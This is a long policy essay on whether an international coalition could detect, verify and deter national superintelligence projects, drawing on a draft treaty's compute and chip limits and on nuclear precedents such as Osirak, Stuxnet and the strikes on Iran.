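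At a summit in Washington later that month, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the subject was ASI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' statements side by side, and the Chinese one refers just to AI. Both governments promised another exchange in or by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that neither side had made clear what kind of incident would justify using the channel.

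Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, China, would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the meeting on 19 November, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. By early December, neither government was known to have published results from a separate session of the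 dialogue.

Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had also agreed to create "joint guardrails" on AI, a technology he said "may be too super." KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. On the same trip, Trump and Xi met President Putin of Russia. The United States, China and Russia are three of the six countries in the coalition that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, but their leaders agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

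Trump changed his tone on guardrails, which he had been reluctant to add in September, but he has not agreed to slow AI development. In Shenzhen that same week he called the technology "almost completely good", and he has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it, according to VOA. Bessent said the military understanding would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, and that American companies needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

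China is not much closer to supporting a halt. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But Gao Wen, who sits on a committee that advises the Chinese state on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that development came first and that fears about AI did not justify holding it back. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals, according to sia.ru's Russian report of his remarks, *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*. Such systems are close to what the declaration's supporters fear, so his exception might offer some room for agreement. He was speaking as an expert, though, and his view may not be government policy.

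Some American politicians want to go much further. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, one of the three people who proposed MAIM and now Meta's chief AI officer, who had warned that humanity might lose control of the technology.

Many American supporters of a slowdown want the United States to extend its lead over China first, to give it room to slow down. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that no lead is likely to feel large enough. Chinese models had consistently trailed American ones in evaluations over the previous year, yet people in Washington kept describing China as catching up or about to win. When Qian asked how far ahead the United States needed to be, nobody had a clear answer. If she is right, a bigger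 lead will not bring the United States closer to joining a coalition. China would also have little reason to join one that the United States would consider only after securing an advantage. If an agreement limited both countries at the same time, they would not have to decide how large a lead was enough, but each would have to trust inspections more than its own lead.

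## How would the coalition know that a state was building a superintelligence?

The coalition would first have to tell inspectors what to look for. Telling them to look for a superintelligence would be useless. Scher and colleagues' draft defines ASI as any AI so superhuman that it could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity, and no inspector could safely test whether a system met that definition.

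The coalition also could not reliably predict that a state was about to build a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI systems by what they can do, but they say nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it. A foreign government would have to make that prediction from spies' reports. A system can become more capable even after training if its owners let it use more computing power on each problem. A state might therefore have something close to superintelligence before its own leaders knew.

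So the coalition needs an observable stand-in for ASI that no builder can avoid, as the first two of MIRI's seven conditions for deterrence require.

### Four possible red lines

Hendrycks would draw the line at fully autonomous AI research, which he calls an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would clearly be warranted if a rival had a huge number of AIs doing such research. This line is close to the point of danger and does not cover ordinary AI development.

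Fully automated AI research is also hard to detect from outside. A data centre where thousands of AI systems answer customers' questions looks much like one where they design new AI. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous research. A state could also keep a few human researchers on the project and truthfully deny that it was fully automated.

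The coalition may also have little time to find out. Some critics think a recursion could produce ASI within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that by most projections it would take months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. Even if they are right, some of that time would pass before the rivals' spies found out that the recursion had begun.

The coalition could draw an earlier line based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a system. The most capable systems tend to be those with the largest training runs, so MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for capability. A developer can estimate it before training starts, so an authority can refuse permission in time. But nobody can count operations from a satellite, and most chips that run AI can also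 train it, so inspectors would need a way to check an owner's claim that its chips were only running existing models.

Concentrations of chips are easier to find, because the largest training runs need thousands of AI chips and the power and cooling to run them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with chips equivalent to as few as about 10,000 Nvidia H100s.

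The coalition could draw its earliest line at the chip factory. TSMC makes most AI chips using versions of a single manufacturing process, which probably only two or three plants support. The coalition could watch those plants and follow each new chip to a declared site. MIRI's summary recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, partly because many data centres don't train AI. But a line at the factory would miss the chips that companies have already bought. A state would also cross it long before any harm occurred, so voters who would support a strike on a fleet of self-improving AIs might not support one on a factory.

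### What the draft would limit

Scher and colleagues propose limiting training, chips and chip-making, and banning some kinds of research. Their draft agreement would prohibit any training run above 10^24 (a trillion trillion) operations. That is about a hundredth of the size of the largest runs, which have probably now exceeded 10^26 operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Models trained before the agreement could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

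Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to report it beforehand and show the authorities the code and data. Both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

The draft also requires any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be housed in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. On fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency, Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. The table applies the same arithmetic to larger clusters, assuming that their chips work together just as efficiently.

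| H100-equivalents | How hard Scher and colleagues think the site is to find | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Challenging | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | May become quite difficult below this size | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

A hidden site with 1,000 chips could complete a banned training run in under two weeks, and it is unclear whether anyone would find it. The ban does leave a margin of safety, because its limit was deliberately set below the level considered dangerous with the algorithms of 2025. To match today's largest runs, a builder would need 1,000 chips for about three years, or 10,000 chips for four months, and intelligence services would probably notice a site with 10,000. The size of the margin is uncertain because nobody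 knows how much computation a dangerous system needs.

The limit of 16 applies to each cluster, so a state could legally own hundreds of small ones. Inspectors would have to make sure that nobody had secretly joined them. The draft therefore treats chips as one cluster if they share a site, have fast connections between them, or work together over a network. It also bans research into methods for spreading a training run across unmonitored sites.

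At declared sites, inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun some of the work to check that the operator had described it honestly. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. For suspected secret sites, the draft provides for challenge inspections, which any party can request. The host must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. That should make it difficult to remove a truckload of chips, but the owners would have plenty of time to delete files.

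The 24 hours begin only when the Council calls for an inspection. Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The host and the requesting state must also agree on the inspectors, and no party has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

The best source on a small secret project might be someone who works on it. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, and that only hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced work. Governments could interview many of these people and notice if several disappeared from public view. The draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum, which a frightened engineer might value more than a promise of anonymity.

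### How better algorithms erode the limits

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computation, but the rate is uncertain. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found an annual factor of two to six. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates from three to 60. An appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median of about ten, with a range from two to 400, and warns that the method is quite unreliable.

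Even if algorithms improved only threefold each year, a fixed limit would become ineffective fairly quickly. After five years, a system that once took 10^24 operations to train would take about 4 × 10^21. To keep such systems banned, the coalition would have to lower its limit to that level, which is less than the draft now lets anyone use without asking. Sixteen unmonitored chips could do that much training in three days. If algorithms improved tenfold each year, the limit would have to fall that far in under two and a half years. At 60 times a year, it would take about 16 months. *The Closing Window* warns that limits on computing power would probably stop working if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card.

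The official who runs the draft's technical body could lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but after 30 days either the United States or China could veto the change. This is why Scher and colleagues also want to ban research into better training methods. Such a ban would be much harder to check than a limit on chips because, as they concede, some projects might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Progress can also come in jumps, as it did with the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. By an estimate they cite, it cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

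There is some evidence that a halt would slow this erosion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured improvement came from growing computing budgets rather than from many separate inventions. On its extrapolations, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, and both helped more at larger scales. If this is right, a state restricted to small hidden clusters would benefit less from new algorithms than the headline rates imply. That would give the coalition more time, though it would still need to keep lowering the limit.

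A state could also test the limits openly. It might train a model with 1.1 × 10^24 operations and blame the excess on an accounting error, then use a little more the next time. It might train a system in stages and argue that each stage was a separate run. It could ask for one of the exemptions the draft allows for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, and then build something more general. Few governments would risk a war over a run 10 per cent above the limit, so the coalition would need small penalties it was willing to impose every time, such as extra inspections or the surrender of some chips.

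### Can rivals see enough of each other's work?

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) criticises MAIM for assuming that the United States and China can follow each other's progress. Arnold thinks they would focus too much on computation, chips and data centres and overlook advances in algorithms, model design and the use of data. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost much less to develop than its American rivals. Arnold also expects progress to come in many laboratories at once, and in bursts that could be too fast for intelligence agencies to follow.

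His last objection is that spying could cause trouble. An agent who learns how close a rival is to building a superintelligence may also steal what his own country needs to build one first. The rival also has good reason to spread false information, because a project that seems to be struggling is less likely to attract sabotage.

Arnold warns that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was racing towards superintelligence. American agencies might also miss an important new model design and do nothing until it was too late. He thinks they have a harder job than their Chinese counterparts, because security at Western laboratories is lax while Chinese companies work closely with a secretive state. But many Chinese companies publish their models, which helps American agencies.

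Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are problems with any race to superintelligence. Rivals would fear each other's hidden projects even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and inspections and regular talks would make mistakes less likely. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise red line. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. Similarly, courts enforce laws that require people to behave "reasonably", although the word has no exact meaning.

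Abandoning MAIM wouldn't make China's laboratories any easier to see, but that doesn't show that the threat would fall on the right target. An attack on a power grid is obvious once the lights go out, whereas a successful secret AI project might show no obvious sign until it was nearly finished. A court also hears both sides before it decides what was reasonable, while a government that thought it had weeks to act might hear only from its own spies.

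The draft agreement would remove some of the difficulties Arnold identifies, because members would admit inspectors and stop most of the research that he thinks foreign observers would miss. Members would still have to watch non-members in much the way he describes, using satellites, informers and stolen documents.

### What the nuclear test ban taught

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington asked for seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that these numbers were based on how much doubt each government was willing to accept rather than on seismology. The talks for a complete ban failed, and the treaty the two countries signed that year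 did not ban underground tests.

Daley uses this history to examine a more modest agreement than the declaration. The United States and China would declare their large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them, but both could go on developing AI. He thinks even this would be difficult, because the information that reassures an inspector is also useful to a spy. Records of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory ran experiments, which sites did military work and how fast a country could gather computing power for an emergency. The inspected state would also have to worry that a rival could store the data and analyze it with future AI.

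States can count missile silos by satellite because silos are large, fixed and plainly military. An AI data centre is also easy to see, but it is as hard to tell what it is being used for as it is with a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An inspector who wants to know what a fermenter is producing may have to learn a company's secrets. Daley would have engineers design monitoring equipment that revealed only whether the owner had kept to the agreement, and let the owner check what the equipment had collected. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

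Opponents of an agreement can also use doubts about detection to argue against it. A country can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a complete test ban emphasized this possibility, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what would happen to a country caught trying it. Daley expects similar arguments over secret training runs. Opponents would demand more intrusive inspections, the inspected state would resist them as spying, and opponents would then cite the resulting gaps in inspection as another reason to object.

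Daley concludes, "We will not prove the negative," and calls for monitoring that would expose serious cheating early enough to respond. Panda and James McKeon (2026) conclude in a newsletter article, *Trust, but P(verify)*, that politics has been a bigger obstacle to nuclear verification than technology. They warn that governments facing a dangerous technology find it hard to dismiss the worst case, especially when they are uncertain about an adversary.

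It would be harder to persuade a parliament to accept any remaining doubt about detection than it would be with a ban on underground nuclear tests. On the coalition's premise, nobody would survive if inspectors missed a single superintelligence, whereas a superpower could have survived missing one nuclear test. A low limit on training helps, because a state that got away with one run slightly above it would probably still be far from superintelligence. Missing some breaches would then be tolerable, provided inspectors caught the project before it grew much larger.

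### When most alarms are false

An alarm would be weak grounds for a strike, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose 2 per cent of the states under suspicion are breaking the rules, and the coalition's monitoring flags 90 per cent of violators but also 5 per cent of innocent states. In 1,000 such cases, it would flag 18 of the 20 violators and 49 of the 980 innocent states. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27 per cent, would be real.

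A coalition that attacked after every alarm would hit nearly three innocent states for each guilty one and would still miss two violators. Under the earlier formula for deciding on a strike, leaders who were certain that ASI would kill everyone would accept up to a 26 per cent chance of nuclear war if they saw a 50 per cent chance that the project was real and would succeed. If they put that chance at 27 per cent, they would accept only about a 13 per cent chance of nuclear war.

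More evidence would help a great deal if it came from an independent source. Suppose the coalition follows each alarm with a second test that has the same error rates but whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. About 87 per cent of the states flagged by both tests would be violators, although requiring both tests would catch only 81 per cent of all violators. A challenge inspection could provide such a test, but a second intelligence report from the same informer would not.

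Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American claims that the country had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons relied heavily on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. The CIA did not interview him until after the invasion, and he later admitted that he had lied. American analysts also thought that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for uranium centrifuges, but international inspectors judged that the tubes were more likely for artillery rockets. Analysts could misjudge the purpose of a large order of AI chips in the same way.

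Iraq had pursued nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give them up under inspection. Iraq instead secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons that summer, without keeping full records. It also denied until 1995 that it had ever tried to make biological weapons. When it later said that the weapons were gone, it could not prove it, and it had lied too often for others to put much trust in what it said.

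Inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and returned in November 2002. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for the weapons, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no significant stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons when the war began.

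Duelfer concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to end UN sanctions without letting Iran, his main enemy, discover how weak he was. Saddam also had reason to distrust inspectors. American newspapers reported in 1999 that the United States had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces, which is the danger Daley describes. A government may therefore obstruct inspectors even when it has no forbidden weapons to hide.

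Better monitoring might not have prevented the Iraq war, since some American officials had wanted to remove Saddam for years and the invasion began while inspectors were still asking for more time. But the doubt he had left about his weapons made it much easier to win support for the invasion.

The draft agreement would prevent a repeat, among its members, of Iraq's secret destruction of weapons in 1991. Members could destroy AI chips only under supervision, and inspectors would count even broken chips as working until somebody had certified their destruction. Nobody could certify the deletion of a dangerous model in the same way, because a state could not prove that it had kept no copy. A weak state with a powerful neighbour might also prefer to leave others unsure about what it had kept, as Saddam did with Iran.

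## Could an attack stop the project?

Even if the alarm is genuine and the coalition agrees to act, the project could survive the attack. A threat of denial does much less to deter a defector that expects to rebuild within months.

### What an attacker could reach

The biggest AI projects are easy targets. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that these projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that a state cannot easily put them underground. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that introduced MAIM, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) add that no current defence can protect a data centre on the surface from hypersonic missiles. They think an attacker would probably not need missiles, because a data centre also stops when its power or cooling fails, and hackers or insiders could spoil a training run.

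A state could build its data centre underground. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect this to take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and to bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Engineers would have to cool the world's largest supercomputer below ground, and they could hardly enlarge it if the project turned out to need ten times as many chips. Rivals would also have several extra years to sabotage the site before it opened.

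These estimates come from people who want AI projects to stay vulnerable. They propose that states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that neither could protect itself from the other's weapons. The coalition could write such a rule into its treaty, but a defector outside the treaty would ignore it.

Chips may be the defector's weakest point. Only a few companies can make the best ones, and Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply for months or years. Destroying a defector's chips would accomplish far more if an embargo kept it from buying replacements.

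### What would survive

A trained AI system made up of a trillion numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Developers save copies during training so that a hardware fault doesn't destroy weeks of work. If a defector kept its latest copy somewhere else, it would lose only the chips and a little recent progress in an attack on the data centre, and it could resume training wherever it had enough other chips. Once training was complete, it could run the system on far fewer chips than it had used to train it.

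In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that a state could rebuild its data centres, move training to other data centres, or spread it across many sites. A sufficiently motivated military project might move into hardened underground sites. They also doubt that cyberattacks alone would be enough, and add that an attacker cannot make a very convincing threat if it isn't confident its attack would work.

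In a race between two powers, the one that is behind might also steal its rival's model. Theft wouldn't help the coalition, because it would leave two dangerous systems instead of one. Delaney suggests that an attacker could plant malicious code in a rival's model, or claim to have done so, to make the rival afraid to use it for military work. This tactic too suits a struggle for power better than a ban, because a superintelligence that its builders distrusted would still endanger everyone else.

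The most drastic measure Delaney considers is a nuclear explosion high above the country, which he thinks could set its AI development back by years. It would also wreck the power grid, which is hard to reconcile with the draft agreement's limits on harm to civilians.

### When is delay enough?

Delaney estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that China will expect American ASI to leave it almost powerless. Combining this with his estimates for a Chinese attack and an American retreat, he gives MAIM about a one in four chance of slowing AI by six months or more. A six-month delay is a low bar, and the estimate concerns the United States and China, the two countries that would be hardest to stop.

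Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND object that even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter a state, because a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. In the defector's calculation set out earlier, not building would then be worth no more than failing, so a government would give up only if it thought failure was certain.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping ASI. A state that expected sabotage would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. It might choose safer methods if its rivals reserved their harshest threats for the riskiest ones. If it fortified its project and refused to negotiate, its rivals would know its intentions and could justify stronger action. They also doubt that any state would, in practice, continue regardless of the consequences.

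This is a better defence of MAIM than of the declaration. Hendrycks and Khoja want to hold off ASI for some years, until states can set up a system of inspections. In a race, a state can lose its lead if it is delayed by even a few months, so the threat of delay has some deterrent effect. If everyone else had halted, no rival could overtake a defector during a six-month delay, so it would lose only money and time.

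Delay could still be enough for the coalition if it could attack again in time. Suppose the coalition first attacks when the project is 12 months from completion. Each attack sets the project back by 6 months, and the coalition needs 11 months after each one to find the rebuilt project and attack again. The defector would finish 30 months after the first attack, despite being attacked three times. If each attack set the project back by 12 months instead, it would never finish.

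The first attack also has to come early. If the defector had only 4 months of work left and the attack set it back 6 months, it would finish in 10 months, before the second attack. So after each attack, the defector must need more time to finish than the coalition needs to attack again. The fairly short breakout time under the draft agreement makes this condition harder to meet.

The defector can also improve its position between attacks by hiding the next site better and dividing its chips among several places. Better algorithms would help it too. If they cut the computation needed to train a given system by a factor of three in a year, then a year after losing two-thirds of its chips, the defector could train that system as quickly as it could have before the attack.

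### Two reactors

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before Iraq began operating it. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. The attack succeeded in the narrow sense that Iraq never rebuilt the reactor.

In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq had been drifting towards a nuclear option before the attack but had no organised weapons programme. Afterwards Saddam Hussein set up a secret weapons programme with far more money and staff. Without the reactor, his scientists turned to enriching uranium, which was slower and harder. They wasted a great deal of effort, but she concluded that ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

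The strike therefore blocked one route to a bomb and strengthened Iraq's determination to find another. Its defenders can fairly say that without it, Iraq might eventually have taken the plutonium route and reached a bomb sooner. But foreign technicians and international inspectors could watch Osirak, while much of the later programme stayed hidden until after the Gulf War.

Israel destroyed another reactor on 6 September 2007, at Al Kibar in the Syrian desert. American officials said North Korea had helped to build it. Syria denied that it was a reactor and cleared the site. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that the destroyed building was very probably a reactor. Syria is not known to have built another.

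Israel's 2007 attack on Syria's reactor is the best historical example of an attack that stopped a project. Syria depended on foreign help and seems to have had no comparable alternative. Within four years it was also in a civil war, so nobody knows whether it would have tried again in peacetime. Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018, and its silence made it easier for President Assad to pretend that nothing important had happened. The draft agreement requires a public statement, which would prevent the coalition from helping a defector save face in the same way.

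### Sabotage by software

Hendrycks and his co-authors use the computer worm Stuxnet as their example of covert sabotage. Press reports attribute the worm to the United States and Israel. It damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, by making them spin at the wrong speeds. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges Iran had installed by late 2009.

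Iran replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet had broken within months, and by 2013 it had about twice as many. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay judged that the worm had caused only a modest, temporary setback. The attack had taken great skill and preparation, but Iran could make new centrifuges itself. A defector that could not make its own AI chips would find physical damage harder to repair. But if the sabotage only spoiled a training run, the defector could repeat the run once it had found the fault.

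### What studies of these attacks found

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann assembled the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, and tested statistically what set those cases apart. States were more likely to attack, or to consider it, if they had fought the other country before, if that country was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests.

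Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* (2011) assesses whether attacks on nuclear programmes worked, in cases ranging from Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, to Iran and Iraq's attacks on each other's reactors in the 1980s, to the strike on Al Kibar in Syria. Kreps and Fuhrmann concluded that some attacks had delayed the target's progress towards a bomb, but they doubted that the conditions behind those successes would hold in Iran. Any such judgement depends on a guess about how fast the programme would have advanced without the attack, and there are too few cases to estimate this statistically.

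The 2010 study also found that states have mostly considered attacking the programmes of enemies they already feared. The coalition would therefore have little precedent to follow, because its members would have to be ready to attack any defector, including a friendly democracy.

### Iran since June 2025

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Those efforts became a much larger test of denial in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites over 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. President Trump said the programme had been "obliterated".

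American intelligence agencies gave a more modest assessment. Before the attack, they thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* (2026). Afterwards they thought it would need nine months to a year, so the bombing had added about six months. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, partly to keep it from getting a bomb. Two months later, the estimate had not changed. The article's sources and outside analysts said this was partly because American attacks had concentrated on conventional forces, and partly because there were few major nuclear targets that could be destroyed readily and safely.

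Iran had already made about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to bomb grade. The IAEA thinks this would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, thinks Iran still has all of it, probably in tunnels too deep for American bombs to reach. American officials have considered sending troops to fetch it.

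The estimates may understate the damage, because Israel also killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former UN weapons inspector, thinks the killings have made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. He told reporters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". A coalition that kept to the measures listed in Article XII would leave a defector's know-how largely intact.

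By early December 2026, almost 18 months after the June 2025 attack, there was no public evidence that Iran had built a bomb. If the intelligence estimate was right, Iran had had enough time to build one, so something other than the physical setback must have held it back. It may never have decided to build a bomb, which it has always denied wanting, or it may have feared that its enemies would notice and attack again.

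Some signs suggest that denial has lasted. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in October that nothing indicated that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to an Arabic report in Asharq Al-Awsat. A later report in the same newspaper says Iran has been building a fortified site inside a mountain unusually fast since December 2025. Albright's institute, which identified the site, said its purpose was unclear but that it could not rule out a nuclear one. Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike another underground site, Pickaxe Mountain, where Israel believes Iran keeps centrifuges and some of its uranium. In November he said that the United States hadn't seen "any real activity there" (Rai, 2026, *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume*).

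The attacks also left outsiders much less able to monitor the programme. Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, according to Bloomberg's *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Iran has since kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. In November the agency still could not say where the enriched uranium was, and it did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared on 12 June 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) notes that inspectors had planned to visit the plant on 13 June, the day the bombing began.

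Iran says it will not readmit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war has ended permanently and the United States has met its conditions. On 18 November, China and Russia, which would both belong to the coalition that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, joined Iran in calling for credible guarantees against further attacks before inspections resume. In the arithmetic above, an attacker takes longer to find its next target once the inspectors are gone. A coalition that bombed a defector could lose its access to information about the project when it most needed to know what had survived.

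### Drones and data centres

Iran's retaliation in 2026 provided the first direct evidence about attacks on large commercial data centres. On 1 March, the day after the war began, drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates. Another landed near an AWS facility in Bahrain and damaged it. Reuters' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* called the UAE strike the first military action to disrupt a major American technology company's data centre.

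The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Banking apps and other services in the region went down. AWS divides each of its regions into at least three separate zones so that the others can keep running if one fails. That design did not protect against damage to several zones at once, and in April the whole Bahrain region went offline after a second zone there was disrupted. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). It was still working on the other two UAE zones.

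A few drones, one of which didn't hit the building, put data centres out of action for more than six months. An AI data centre might be easier to hit. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* says such centres tend to be far larger than the ones Iran damaged and cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt of capacity. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) adds that data centres' guards, fences and cameras are there to stop intruders, not missiles.

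Most of the customers' work survived, however. AWS said that most customers had moved elsewhere before the losses became permanent, using backups where they had them. AP found that the disruption had remained local. Customers could move because Amazon had data centres in dozens of other regions, and those who lost data for good had kept it in one place. A small state under embargo with one large AI site would have nowhere to move its training, whereas a superpower with many sites could move it much as Amazon's customers moved their work.

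Governments are already learning from the attacks. The UAE has been planning a five-gigawatt AI campus. According to a Reuters report relayed by BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE* (2026), it is now considering dispersing the buildings across the country, putting some underground and defending them with interceptors. The UAE is worried about Iran, but the same precautions would protect an illegal project from the coalition.

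### How far the comparison goes

A half-built data centre resembles the Osirak and Al Kibar reactors. It is a large investment in one place, most countries could not equip it without foreign suppliers, and an attack would leave no finished product. The coalition could also bomb a data centre at any stage without spreading radioactive material, as bombing a working reactor might. But a working data centre may also serve banks and hospitals, so an attack could hurt people unconnected to the project.

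AI chips are more like centrifuges, since a state can divide them among several buildings and replace them a few at a time. But Iran could make its own centrifuges, while few states could make advanced chips. Centrifuges also need little electricity, so a small enrichment plant is easier to hide than an AI site that is equally important to its project. Both differences would give the coalition an advantage over Iran's attackers, provided it had kept track of the chips already sold.

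Once trained, the model would be most comparable to Iran's missing uranium. It would contain the results of all that industrial effort in a form that was easy to move, and the defector could make as many copies as it liked. An attack could still deprive the defector of the chips needed to run them, but the coalition could never be sure that it had destroyed every copy.

The coalition would therefore have its best chance of stopping a project before training began, when its evidence about the project's purpose would be weakest. If it waited for better evidence, an attack would be less likely to work.

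## Have threats kept states from building nuclear weapons?

The coalition would much prefer that a defector give in before anyone attacks. For half a century, governments have threatened states that wanted nuclear weapons, usually with the loss of aid, trade or protection, and some of those states gave in. It is hard to say how often, because a threat that stops a state from even starting a weapons program leaves little evidence.

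### The states that never started

When a threat stops a government from ever starting a nuclear weapons program, the success doesn't appear in the record, just as the attacks an alliance deters don't. Suppose 20 governments want a bomb, and a threat deters 15 of them before they begin. The other five go ahead, and one of them later gives in under pressure. The record would contain one success and four failures, although the threat worked on 16 of the 20 governments.

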